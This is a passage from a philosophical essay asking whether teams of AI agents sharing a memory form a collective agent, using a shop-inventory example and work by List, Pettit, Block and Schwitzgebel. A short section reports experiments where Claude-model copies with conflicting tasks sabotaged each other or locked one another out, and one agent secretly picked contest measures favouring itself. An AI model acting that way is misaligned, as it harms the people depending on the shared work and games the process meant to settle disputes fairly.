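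Rovane's standard is much more demanding than the three conditions. The robot at the table is an agent though it never deliberates, so a collective could fail her test and still be an agent as modest as the robot. She admits that her account isn't realistic for most very large groups, and says that the further a group departs from it, the less clear our grounds are for treating the group as an agent.

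Her view nevertheless suggests a further test for the stock-keepers. Suppose the planner strongly prefers cheap kettles, and the first worker records that customers keep returning the cheapest ones broken. If the planner orders the cheapest kettles whatever the workers add to the memory, it is deciding from its own point of view. If it switches to a more expensive one because the evidence as a whole supports this, it may be deciding from the collective's point of view. The auditor could then give the same memory to a different planner and see whether it makes the same decision, although two models with similar training might agree because they share preferences.

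## Whether a shared memory plus a planner makes an agent

Developers already pass one planner's memory to another, for instance when they put a newer model in charge of a working system. Whether the same agent continues depends partly on what the planner writes down, what the workers see, and what is kept between jobs. Anthropic has described two of its systems in enough detail to show all three.

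### A research team from 2025

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic, describes a research tool with a lead agent as the planner and several subagents as workers. If a user asks for every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500, the planner makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside the conversation. The system cuts off any conversation longer than 200,000 tokens, so the planner could otherwise lose its plan partway through a long job.

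The planner then creates workers and gives each one an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. A worker has access to these instructions and the results of its own searches, but not to what the other workers are doing. As a result, workers could duplicate each other's work in early versions, when the planner's instructions were often short and vague. On a question about the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

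Each worker searches, judges what it finds, and returns a summary to the planner. The planner combines these findings and decides whether to send out more workers. At the end, another agent adds the citations. In June 2025, the planner had to wait for a whole batch of workers to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime. The plan was saved so that the system could finish one long job, and the design doesn't require it to last any longer.

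The team did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal research test than a single agent running the same model as the planner, but this doesn't show that the team is an integrated whole. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The advantage might be much smaller if the team and the single agent had equal budgets, as in the ratio that Fan and colleagues propose. Any advantage that remained could come from dividing up the search, just as ten strangers who each take a different street will find a lost dog sooner than one person would, without becoming an agent.

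### A successor with a lasting memory

Anthropic's newer product, Managed Agents, lets developers build their own teams of agents. *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the product's documentation in late 2026, describes a planner that can use workers the developer has defined or define new ones as needed. The workers can't have workers of their own. All the agents share one set of files, but each has its own conversation history. A worker keeps its history after it reports, so the planner can ask it further questions later.

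The planner can also write a program that runs many workers in phases and passes results from one to the next. While the program runs, the planner can talk to the user. The planner decides in advance how the work should go, but it doesn't read each result before the next worker uses it.

In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a worker reads an entire order history and passes only 50 to 100 tokens of it to the main agent. The main agent's beliefs about those orders then depend on what the worker included.

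According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent by default loses whatever it has built up when a session ends, unless a developer attaches a memory store, which is a folder of text documents that agents read and edit like any other files. The developer can fill the store in advance, correct entries by hand, or give an agent read-only access. The system saves a version of every change, so an auditor can find out who changed an entry and restore the old one.

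A process other than the planner and the workers can also revise this memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory. A developer can check its changes first or let them take effect automatically. If the stock-keepers used it, they might end up with a belief about a supplier that neither the planner nor any worker had formed. An auditor would have to count this process as part of the collective.

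### Four versions of the stock-keepers

The shop's owner could connect a planner, three workers and a memory in several ways. In each version below, a timer starts the planner every morning, because a language model runs only when something calls it, and the memory file can't do that.

1. With a wiped memory, the workers are fixed functions that the planner calls, and the software empties the memory after each task. The owner has to send the stock levels again every morning.
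2. With a lasting memory, the workers are the same functions, but the levels, counts and open orders stay on file.
3. With correcting workers, the memory lasts and the workers are language models that check its entries against their own sources. Their corrections stand until someone finds newer evidence, and the planner can't overrule them. The owner replaces the planner's model from time to time.
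4. With two planners, the owner has told one to keep between 40 and 120 kettles, and her business partner has told the other never to hold more than 20. Both write to the same lasting memory, the workers follow whichever instruction came last, and no rule settles conflicts.

An auditor can do the same five things to each version.

An auditor can test whether an entry in the shared memory works as a belief by changing it. Suppose a scan shows 15 boxes of six kettles, and the auditor changes the count on file from 90 to 20. If the entry works as a belief, it should affect the orders at first and then be corrected by the scan. If the workers are just functions, the planner orders 60 kettles to bring the recorded count to 80, and the shelf ends up with 150. The entry stays wrong until the planner next requests a scan, unless the memory is wiped that evening, in which case the entry disappears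 without being corrected. A worker that can correct entries compares the count with the boxes, restores the 90, and holds back the order even if the planner has already added it to the plan. If there are two planners, the first orders 60 kettles, while the second has a target of 20 and orders none. Once the scan restores the 90, the second planner would send 70 back.

In Managed Agents, swapping the planner's model means changing one line of the planner's definition. If the memory is wiped, the new planner will keep the same stock levels only because the owner sends them again. If the memory lasts, the new planner finds the levels there, along with a record of an order for 70 kettles that it would otherwise have placed again. If the workers can correct entries, it also gets what they have learnt, such as that a supplier who says "two days" usually takes four. If there are two planners, replacing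 either one with a more persistent model could take the shop from full shelves to nearly empty ones, because the shop's apparent goal would depend on which planner gives up first.

Suppose the auditor removes the second worker, which collects prices and delivery times. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish redundant information, which several parts of a system each carry, from synergistic information, which is available only from the parts together. A system can lose one source of redundant information without much harm, but losing any part may destroy synergistic information. The shop's choice of supplier depends on synergistic information, because neither the stock count nor the delivery time settles it alone. If 12 kettles are left and three sell each day, a supplier that takes six days is too slow, but with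 30 left it would be fast enough.

Removing the second worker will therefore hurt every version, but this doesn't show that the worker was a member, since a robot also fails without its camera. How each version responds to the loss is more informative. When the workers are functions, only the planner can arrange a replacement. A correcting worker that finds no delivery times on file could ask the suppliers itself and record the answers. Two planners might each create a replacement and give it different instructions.

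Suppose the main supplier closes. A planner whose memory is wiped every night finds out when an order is refused, buys elsewhere, and has to find out again the next morning. With a lasting memory, it has to find out only once. If the workers can correct entries in the memory, any of them can record the closure, and a plan that names the old supplier is no longer carried out. If there are two planners, one might mark the supplier closed and the other, working from an older plan, might mark it open again.

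If the owner stops sending messages, a planner whose memory is wiped finds no target stock levels and orders nothing, because the goal was stored only in her messages. Had she put the levels in the timer's standing instruction, even this version would have kept going for a month. So a goal can persist without a shared memory, as long as it is stored somewhere the planner reads. A shop with a lasting memory carries on, whether or not it has workers who make corrections. A shop with two planners also carries on, but each planner undoes the other's work, and the people who could settle the conflict aren't answering.

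### Verdicts on the four versions

On the lenient reading, a version meets a condition if the system does the right thing in normal operation, whichever part of it is responsible. An entry counts as a belief if someone reads it and acts on it, a level counts as a goal if falling below it leads to an order, and any reliable way of getting from the two to an order counts as processing. On the strict reading, these things must also belong to the collective. The beliefs have to respond to what the members find out, the goal has to persist when the planner is replaced and when the owner is silent, and the orders can't all depend on one member's judgment.

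In the table, the first answer in each pair is for the lenient reading and the second for the strict one.

| Version | Representation | Motivation | Processing | Is some agent present? | Is the collective that agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped memory | yes / no | yes / no | yes / no | yes, the planner | no |
| Lasting memory | yes / no | yes / yes | yes / no | yes | no |
| Correcting workers | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes | yes |
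| Two planners | yes / no | no / no | no / no | yes, two | no |

The answers depend on each version behaving as described. The "yes" answers for correcting workers need the most caution, because a language model that is allowed to correct workers may not do so.

If the memory is wiped, the planner is still an agent at work every morning, but the collective is not an agent. Its workers are only functions, so the planner's beliefs and goals explain every order. The wiping doesn't prevent the collective from being an agent, because Pettit doesn't require a group to last.

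When the memory lasts between sessions, the agent is no longer just the planner. Each session starts afresh, so Tuesday's planner gets information about Monday's order only from the file, even if the same model did the planning on both days. Whatever has wanted at least 40 kettles since January must therefore include the memory as well as the model currently reading it. This is why the version with a lasting memory passes the strict test for motivation.

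The system is still a single agent with a replaceable planner and some tools, rather than a collective that is itself an agent. The workers are functions, and at any moment one model judges everything and can rewrite any entry in the shared memory. The successive planners don't form a group either, because each can undo whatever the last one decided, except where the owner has prevented changes.

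Once workers can correct entries, the planner's attitudes no longer explain every order. In the audit, the planner had read the entry as 20, wanted 60 more kettles and written the plan, yet no order went out because the first worker had counted the boxes. The worker's belief doesn't explain everything either, such as the choice of suppliers or the levels. To explain what the shop did, we have to mention the entry, the levels and the arrangement that gave priority to the worker's evidence. The goal also stays the same when the planner is replaced. If the five interventions give these results, the collective is an agent, though about as simple as the robot at the table.

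This system is more than a planner with alert assistants, because the planner can't ignore the workers and their corrections remain in the shared memory after the planner is gone. But correcting the memory isn't enough to make a worker a member of the group. A script that copied every scan into the memory would also have restored the figure of 90, and no one would call it a member. The worker has to judge something, such as whether 15 boxes of six are full, or whether a scan that shows no kettles means empty shelves or a broken scanner.

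This version can also turn into the previous one without anyone changing a setting. If the workers always defer to what the planner seems to expect, their right to correct entries makes no difference, and the planner alone is in control again. An auditor would notice this only by planting errors and checking whether the workers correct them.

### Two planners and one file

Two planners that share a memory but have opposite instructions are two separate agents. Both read the memory's entries and act on them, but no stock level recorded there prompts the same response from the whole system. For example, when the stock falls to 30 kettles, the first planner buys more and the second tries to get rid of ten.

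The usual protection for shared files doesn't resolve disagreements between planners. Anthropic's memory stores can reject an edit if the entry has changed since the writer last read it, which prevents accidental overwrites. But suppose the second planner reads "keep 40 to 120" and replaces it with "keep at most 20". The first then reads the new entry and changes it back. Both edits pass the check because each planner had read the latest version before overwriting it.

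Two planners with the same goal could also fail. If both read a count of 38 and each orders 70 kettles before either has listed its order, the shop will have 178, far above its maximum. The planners share a belief and a goal, but nothing ensures that only one of them places the order. This problem is much easier to fix, since requiring a planner to claim a product before ordering it would be enough.

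Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some evidence of how language models respond to opposite instructions. In one experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

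A truce doesn't make a group agent, any more than two neighbours become one person when they stop arguing about a fence. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents stopped and asked for a human to intervene, which would get the stock-keepers nowhere while the owner was at sea. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The losers then gave up their original instructions and left the program to the winner. (The eventual winner had privately looked for measures that would favour its own language.)

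If the two planners settled the kettle levels this way and both kept to the result, the shop would have one goal instead of two, and the planners would have made the missing rule themselves. One contest could still be a bargain between separate agents, so an auditor would want to check whether the planners used the same rule for the next conflict and whether a new planner accepted it too.

### Why the parts don't decide

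The version with a lasting memory and the version with correcting workers could have identical diagrams, each showing a planner, three workers and a memory. The diagrams may not show that the workers are functions in one version and language models in the other. Even if the workers are language models in both, the versions could differ in permissions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can share a store with different access rights, so a developer could stop the workers from correcting the memory by giving them read-only access.

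Having all the parts also doesn't guarantee that any agent is managing the kettle stock. Suppose the third function buys 60 kettles every Monday whatever happens, and the planner only copies the counts and orders into the memory for the owner's accountant. Nothing in the shop would respond to an empty shelf. The planner might be an agent with the goal of keeping tidy records, but neither it nor the collective would have the goal of keeping kettles in stock.

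A group can be an agent without a shared memory or a planner. The actor-critic system that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse has no planner and no file of notes, yet it passes their test for a collective agent. Whether a group is an agent depends on how its parts affect one another, which can be measured.

### Do groups of language models act as a whole?

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure whether groups of language models are integrated wholes or just collections of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many of them there were. After each round, they learnt only whether the total was too high or too low.

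If the target is 253, ten identical whole-number guesses can never add up to it, because their sum always ends in zero. If all the agents also react to feedback the same way, the total may jump back and forth over the target. So the agents have to behave differently from one another, without being able to agree on how.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules of the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the measures was

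*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *V*<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*<sub>k,t</sub> is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. As a simple example of synergy, if two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin doesn't help us predict whether the two match, but seeing both gives us the answer.

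After corrections for bias, *S* was above zero with all three prompts when the groups were pooled. But only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so we can't yet use the measure to determine whether a particular group is integrated.

The prompts made more difference to how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted it no better than chance with the first two prompts, but clearly better than chance with the instruction to think about the others (*p* = 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>). With that instruction, the agents also settled into more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that this prompt can turn an aggregate into a collective. But a third agent added almost no information to the best pair, which suggests that the agents were mostly adjusting to the same public feedback. The groups'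 success rates also didn't differ significantly between prompts.

Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success on its own. Each strengthened the other's effect by 27% on the log-odds scale. This fits the shop, where the workers need to know different things but must all rely on the same stock levels.

Three other models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop its guesses from swinging back and forth. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do. All these models are now old, and Riedl used only one task. He also measured synergy mainly between pairs of agents, which would miss any synergy that requires three or more.

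Synergy isn't agency, and Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into it. A spreadsheet cell that subtracts the number of kettles in stock from the required minimum depends on both numbers together, but it has no goals. A low score doesn't rule out agency either. The formula for *S* counts shared information once for each member, so a group whose members all had the same accurate belief could score below zero and still act perfectly well as a unit.

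Ten agents guessing numbers have no planner, no memory store and nothing to tell each other. Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 come closer to a working team. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept proposing changes that clashed, and most of their changes never got into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs in, but only because each agent kept largely to files it had written. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got its changes accepted. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference.

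The agents that kept to their own files would look well coordinated if we only counted conflicts. The stock-keepers could get the same good record if each worker looked after its own products and never read the others' entries, but they would then in effect be running separate shops.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is directly relevant to correcting workers, because it tests whether one member's knowledge can change what a group does. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, when the decisive facts were scattered among the members (a "hidden profile"). They talked and then voted, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups based on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

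If the shop's workers ran on one of those weaker models, the worker that had read the supplier's closure notice might never mention it, or might drop the point once the others had agreed on where to buy. The kettles would then still be on order from a closed company, even though that worker was allowed to correct the shared memory.

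## Whether the conditions admit too much

Thermostats and markets may also meet the three conditions that make the stock-keepers with correcting workers an agent. If they do but plainly aren't agents, then the conditions aren't enough to make something an agent.

One can resist this objection without changing the conditions, by denying that the thing in question meets them or by accepting that it is an agent. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that the conditions aren't sufficient, and all three could still be necessary.

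### From a sunflower to a market

The sunflower has something like a goal, but it copes with only one narrow kind of change, so it fails the processing condition as Pettit understands it.

A thermostat has a reading that follows the room's temperature, a setting for the temperature its owner wants, and a switch that turns on the heating when the reading falls below the setting. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, thinks that even if this makes it a trivial agent, we gain little by seeing it that way, because a mechanical explanation is simpler. But Pettit's reason for excluding the sunflower seems to exclude the thermostat too, because if the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps the heating switched on and does nothing else to warm the room.

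Another example is a robot that picks up rubbish from an office floor and drops it into a bin. If someone moves the bin, the robot looks for it, and if the bin is full, it finds another. Like the robot at the table, it meets all three conditions and is flexible as well. A simpler robot that stored only the bin's original location would keep dropping rubbish there after the bin was moved, and would be closer to the sunflower.

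The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far, after its programmers have written all the sensible replies in advance. A similar machine could manage a shop's stock using a table with one row for every possible state of the shelves and the right order to place in each. For ten products, each with between 0 and 120 units in stock, the table would need 121<sup>10</sup> rows, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, even without taking suppliers into account.

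An interpretivist who saw only this machine's orders would have to call it an agent, but a realist can look for the goal and find that it is missing. The stock-keepers can raise the minimum for kettles from 40 to 60 with a single edit to their shared memory, and that edit affects what they do in every situation. To make the same change in the machine, somebody would have to rewrite every row of its table in which the old order is now too small. The current count selects a row, so the machine may briefly represent the stock, but it has no motivational state and never works out a shortage. It therefore fails the conditions for motivation and processing.

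Markets are harder to exclude. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and growers elsewhere pick more beans. The price carries information about scarcity and moves until supply and demand roughly match. It adjusts in the same way after a dock strike or a shipwreck, and continues to do so as traders retire and new ones replace them. A market therefore has both situational and internal robustness.

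One reason to exclude the market is that buyers and sellers each pursue their own goals, and these goals explain how the price moves. This is a better reason than the lack of an explicit goal of matching supply to demand, because the program of the robot at the table may not contain an explicit goal either.

Everyday speech doesn't help to decide which groups count as agents. In a review of List and Pettit's book, Champagne (2014) notes that it opens with ordinary remarks about groups, such as what generation X values and what the financial markets expect. The theory that follows doesn't cover what generation X values. Champagne suspects that List and Pettit want a definition that includes corporations and excludes ethnic groups, partly because talk of group agents has historically served totalitarian politics.

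### Too many agents, minds or conscious beings

The objection that thermostats aren't agents is different from the objection that nations don't feel pain. People usually take a mind to be something richer than an agent in List and Pettit's sense, with memories, hopes and emotions. A conscious being has experiences; in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. One could accept that the bin robot pursues a goal but deny that it has a mind, or grant it a simple mind without supposing that it feels anything when the bin is full.

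Many people seem to make such distinctions about groups. List cites a study by Knobe and Prinz, whose participants were much more willing to ascribe intentions than feelings to groups. He also cites later work by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian suggesting that the reluctance to ascribe experience to groups depends partly on culture.

### The population of China as a brain

Block gave his most famous example against functionalism in 1978, and the lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* recount it. He imagined that the Chinese government, convinced of functionalism, arranged for the population to realise a human mind for an hour. Each person does the job of one neuron, sending signals to others by radio, and together they control an artificial body. If a mental state is just whatever plays a certain role, this system has the same mental states as a person, including pain. Block found this hard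 to believe, and accused functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* notes that the example is unrealistic, since China has too few people, the process would be far too slow, and the citizens would get bored and careless. But it adds that the story is still intelligible, which is all the argument needs. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that representing the complexity of a mind in this way would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people, as Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about what it would or wouldn't feel may not be worth much.

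The example's main target is qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a headache feels. *Le fonctionnalisme face au problème des qualia*, the French translation of Block's paper, follows a shortened version published in 1990 as "Qualia-based objections to Functionalism".

The objection is much weaker when the claim is only about agency. Suppose the artificial body goes to the kitchen for tea, finds the tin empty, and sets off for the shop. Whether or not the system feels thirsty, it has replaced one belief with another and chosen a new way to get what it wants. Anyone who denies that it is an agent because it feels nothing has made consciousness a condition of agency. Some philosophers do think that real beliefs require experience, and for them the objection still holds. But they should also deny that the bin robot is an agent, so their objection doesn't depend on the system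 being made up of a billion people.

Champagne reports that List and Pettit themselves cite the example to show that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', since the citizens might not know what they are computing. The example fits Pettit's later account of human groups less well, since the system would be more like an ant colony made up of people. A citizen who passes on signals without knowing what they are for doesn't foresee that she is helping to make tea, and Pettit would hardly call her a member of a group agent.

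### The United States as a conscious being

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues from materialism, the view that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organised, to a conclusion most materialists would find absurd. He observes that materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if their bodies were very different.

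He then imagines two alien species. The supersquids' brains are spread across a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light and can detach and swim separately without interrupting the animal's thoughts. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They enjoy Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he was. If both species are conscious, a being can be conscious even when there are gaps between its parts or the parts are themselves animals.

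The United States also has gaps between its parts, and it appears to have the features that materialists consider special about brains, including a large exchange of information among its parts. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, or 10<sup>14</sup> connections in total. The United States has about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> people, each with around 10<sup>8</sup> light-sensitive cells per eye. If only 1/300 of what reaches those cells counts as information from other people, that also gives 10<sup>14</sup> connections.

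Information alone isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge download isn't conscious. But Schwitzgebel argues that the United States also uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself. Its army goes around a mountain in its path, its astronomers watch for dangerous asteroids, and its Census Bureau counts its residents. He thinks the country responds to threats and opportunities at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

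States are among List and Pettit's standard examples of agents, so none of this counts against their conditions. The embarrassing conclusion is that states are conscious, and it requires the further premise that anything organised in this way has experiences. A defender of group agency can reject that premise.

One objection that Schwitzgebel discusses also applies to AI collectives. David Chalmers suggested to him, without endorsing it, that the abilities of the United States might come mostly from its people and only slightly from the relations between them. The extreme case is an anthead, an imagined animal, run by two intelligent creatures who sit in its hump and talk to each other. Schwitzgebel accepts that such an animal might not be conscious, but he thinks the United States is different because so many people exchange so much information. He adds that a rabbit may also owe its ability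 to spot a snake to a single subsystem that passes on its result. Four capable models that exchange short notes about kettles look much more like the two creatures in the hump than like a nation.

Schwitzgebel is not sure what his argument proves. It might give us grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, or challenge materialists to find a criterion that excludes it. It might also be a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind.

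### Whether a firm feels anything

List thinks that groups can be agents with little or no experience. He separates experience from awareness, which he defines by its function. A group is aware of a fact if it explicitly believes the fact and can use and report that belief. In this sense, a police force can be aware of a suspect's address. List describes his university as asleep during the holidays, when its offices are closed and only an emergency, such as a scandal in the press, would wake it.

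To find out whether a group also has experiences, List looks for a rule connecting a system's organisation with experience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a system gathers it from specialised parts and makes it available to the rest. The stock-keepers' shared memory would be an obvious candidate for such a workspace. List objects that the theory describes awareness but doesn't explain why any of the information is felt.

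He relies instead on the integrated information theory of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The theory ties a system's level of consciousness to Φ (phi), a measure of how much its parts depend on one another. In the simplified version that List uses, one divides the parts into two sets, A and B. One keeps the present state of A fixed, chooses the state of B at random, and measures how uncertain this makes the next state of A. The result is EI(B→A). One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two:

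Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Φ is the sum for the division at which the two sets depend on each other least, after adjusting for their sizes. If two switches each reverse their own position at every step, Φ is 0, because neither affects the other. If each copies the other's position, setting one at random makes the other's next position completely uncertain. That is one bit in each direction, so Φ is 2 bits.

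According to the theory, the cerebellum seems to produce no consciousness, despite having more neurons than the cerebral cortex, because it is less integrated. Experiments that apply magnetic pulses to the brain also provide evidence for the theory. The cortex's response is widespread and varied when people are conscious, but becomes local or uniform when they lose consciousness.

List gives three reasons why Φ should be low in groups. Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units. A board of directors would still function to some extent if a random process replaced part of it. And most of a group's information processing happens inside its members' heads. He concludes that a firm's Φ would be far below that of a mouse. Tononi's theory also includes an exclusion postulate, by which only the most integrated level of a nested system is conscious. Since people's brains are more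 integrated than the groups they form, the groups would have no consciousness.

Kramer replies in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that List's reasons fit some groups better than others. A company's publicity department can ignore its personnel department, but players in a team have to respond to one another all the time. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember different things, and people brainstorming together build on one another's ideas. Kramer suggests that a group might be conscious only while working on a shared task, and might see or hear only what the task requires.

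These examples show that members can depend on one another heavily. But Kramer counts only information relevant to the group's task, whereas Φ as List defines it covers everything the parts do. Most of what happens in a tennis player's brain has little to do with the other player, so the pair would still divide easily into two. List's argument therefore probably survives if the theory is right, but that is a large assumption, because the theory remains controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that would have a very high Φ although it only performs mechanical calculations. List can accept this example, since his argument requires only that a high Φ be necessary for rich experience, not that it be sufficient.

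The exclusion postulate is easier to attack. Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, could in principle become more integrated than any voter's brain. One more postal vote would then make every voter unconscious without changing their behavior. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) defends a more refined principle against consciousness in groups made of conscious members. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle may not exclude actual groups and seems ad hoc.

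Little of this carries over directly to an AI collective. List can assume that people's brains have a high Φ, but nobody can assume this about the workers in the shop. Φ is also a property of a physical system, so a diagram of who sends messages to whom wouldn't reveal it. We would have to examine the computers that run the models.

### Ways to narrow the conditions

The simplest reply to the objection that the conditions count too many things as agents is to accept that a thermostat is an agent, though one that can do very little. Agents differ enormously in what they can do, and on this reply we should focus on the capable ones.

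Pettit's stricter requirement of flexibility excludes both the sunflower and the thermostat. If we also require a system's beliefs and goals to be separate states that can change independently, we exclude the look-up table too.

List's argument for realism suggests another restriction, that something counts as an agent only if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. This excludes a thermostat, because its wiring explains everything it does. Economists explain the price of coffee by what buyers and sellers want, without ascribing desires to the market. But they treat each coffee company as a single agent that maximises its profits. So this restriction can exclude a market while admitting the firms that trade in it.

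Pauer-Studer would add deliberation about ends to the conditions for agency. Suppose a hungry man believes there is food in the café round the corner, and walks there. His hunger and belief cause him to go, but he can also ask whether he should, since it might be healthier to cook at home. For Pauer-Studer, reliably taking the means to his ends isn't enough, because he could do that all his life without asking whether he had any reason to pursue them.

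Pauer-Studer develops this with ideas from Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who hold that certain standards are part of being an agent, much as a roof and walls are part of being a house. Korsgaard includes moral principles among these standards. Pauer-Studer finds this too ambitious, because bad people are agents too. She prefers Velleman's view that agents aim to do what makes sense to them, and adds that what makes sense depends on who they are. A group's constitution determines whether it is a university or a cartel, and therefore which decisions and procedures make sense for it. She also argues that a procedure for combining votes can't create a group agent, because there must already be an agent to judge whether the procedure suits it.

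| Case | Lenient reading of the three conditions | Flexibility and separate beliefs and goals | Needed for explanation | Deliberation about ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | arguably | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Bin robot | yes | yes | doubtful | no |
| Look-up table | yes | no | doubtful | no |
| Market | yes | doubtful | no | no |
| China brain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
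| United States | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The China brain meets every condition because it copies a person, who can deliberate and whose behaviour we explain by beliefs and desires. Only a condition about what the system is made of or what it feels would exclude it.

### What a group has to do to convince us

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit (2014) also restricts what counts as evidence of agency, without changing the conditions themselves. He distinguishes evidence from how a system copes with its impersonal surroundings, as with the robot and the bottles, from evidence of how it deals with other agents, for example by making a contract and keeping it. Both kinds may be relevant with a human being, but Pettit holds that in practice only dealings with others, observed directly or indirectly, can establish that a group is an agent. The group agents we recognise can therefore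 all make contracts and commitments.

Traffic illustrates why watching a group cope with its surroundings may not be enough to show that it is an agent. Suppose 3,000 drivers go home each evening by one of two roads. The north road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and the south road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. The traffic will settle with 2,000 cars on the north road and 1,000 on the south, and both journeys will take 30 minutes. If roadworks add 10 minutes to the north road, 500 drivers will switch, and both journeys will take 35 minutes.

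Each driver choosing between two routes wants to get home sooner, and that is enough to explain why the two journeys come to take equally long. An observer could predict the same result by supposing that the traffic wants the times to be equal, but the explanation doesn't need that supposition. The coffee market can likewise be explained by the aims of the people in it. The same may be true of any crowd, however well it adapts to its surroundings, because people bring their own purposes to whatever they do together. It is harder to leave the company out of the explanation when it honours a contract after everyone who signed it has left, since the new staff have to treat the promise as the company's and not as their own.

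This reasoning seems to depend on members who have attitudes independent of the group. Drivers would want to get home even if there were no other traffic. The third worker in the shop doesn't want to buy kettles until it reads its instructions. We could still explain an order by citing what the worker wants, but it wants this only because of its place in the collective, so our explanation would still depend on the arrangement we were trying to leave out. We may therefore learn more about the stock-keepers by watching how they cope with late deliveries than we would learn about a human group in the same way.

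That holds only up to a point. The instructions may come from the planner, whose own attitudes could then explain every order. Models also have tendencies from their training, such as a bias towards the first supplier on a list. An auditor could run the same models without their roles in the shop to see how much of the pattern remains. Some AI collectives are like traffic. In a market where each AI agent buys and sells for a different owner, every member has a goal that doesn't depend on the others, so Pettit's caution applies in full.

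Dealings with others may be weaker evidence of agency in an AI collective than in a company, because a language model can write "we promise to deliver by Friday" whether or not the collective acts on it. The promise is evidence about the collective only if it is stored in the shared memory and changes what the workers order.

### What each reply costs

If a thermostat counts as an agent, the word "agent" becomes much less informative. A developer who worries that several simple systems might accidentally form a collective agent would learn little from hearing that they had, since a heating system would also qualify. The developer would mainly need to know how capable the agent was and what it was pursuing. Champagne suspects that calling a group an agent does more to make the speaker confident than to make the group real, and that suspicion is hard to dismiss if thermostats count as agents.

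Requiring flexibility doesn't set a clear boundary, since there are many intermediate cases between the sunflower and the bin robot. It also doesn't clearly exclude markets. Interpretivists can't add the requirement that beliefs and goals be separate states, because they judge by behaviour alone. Realists can, but they risk excluding a system merely because its internal structure is unfamiliar, which is the prejudice Schwitzgebel's alien examples are meant to expose.

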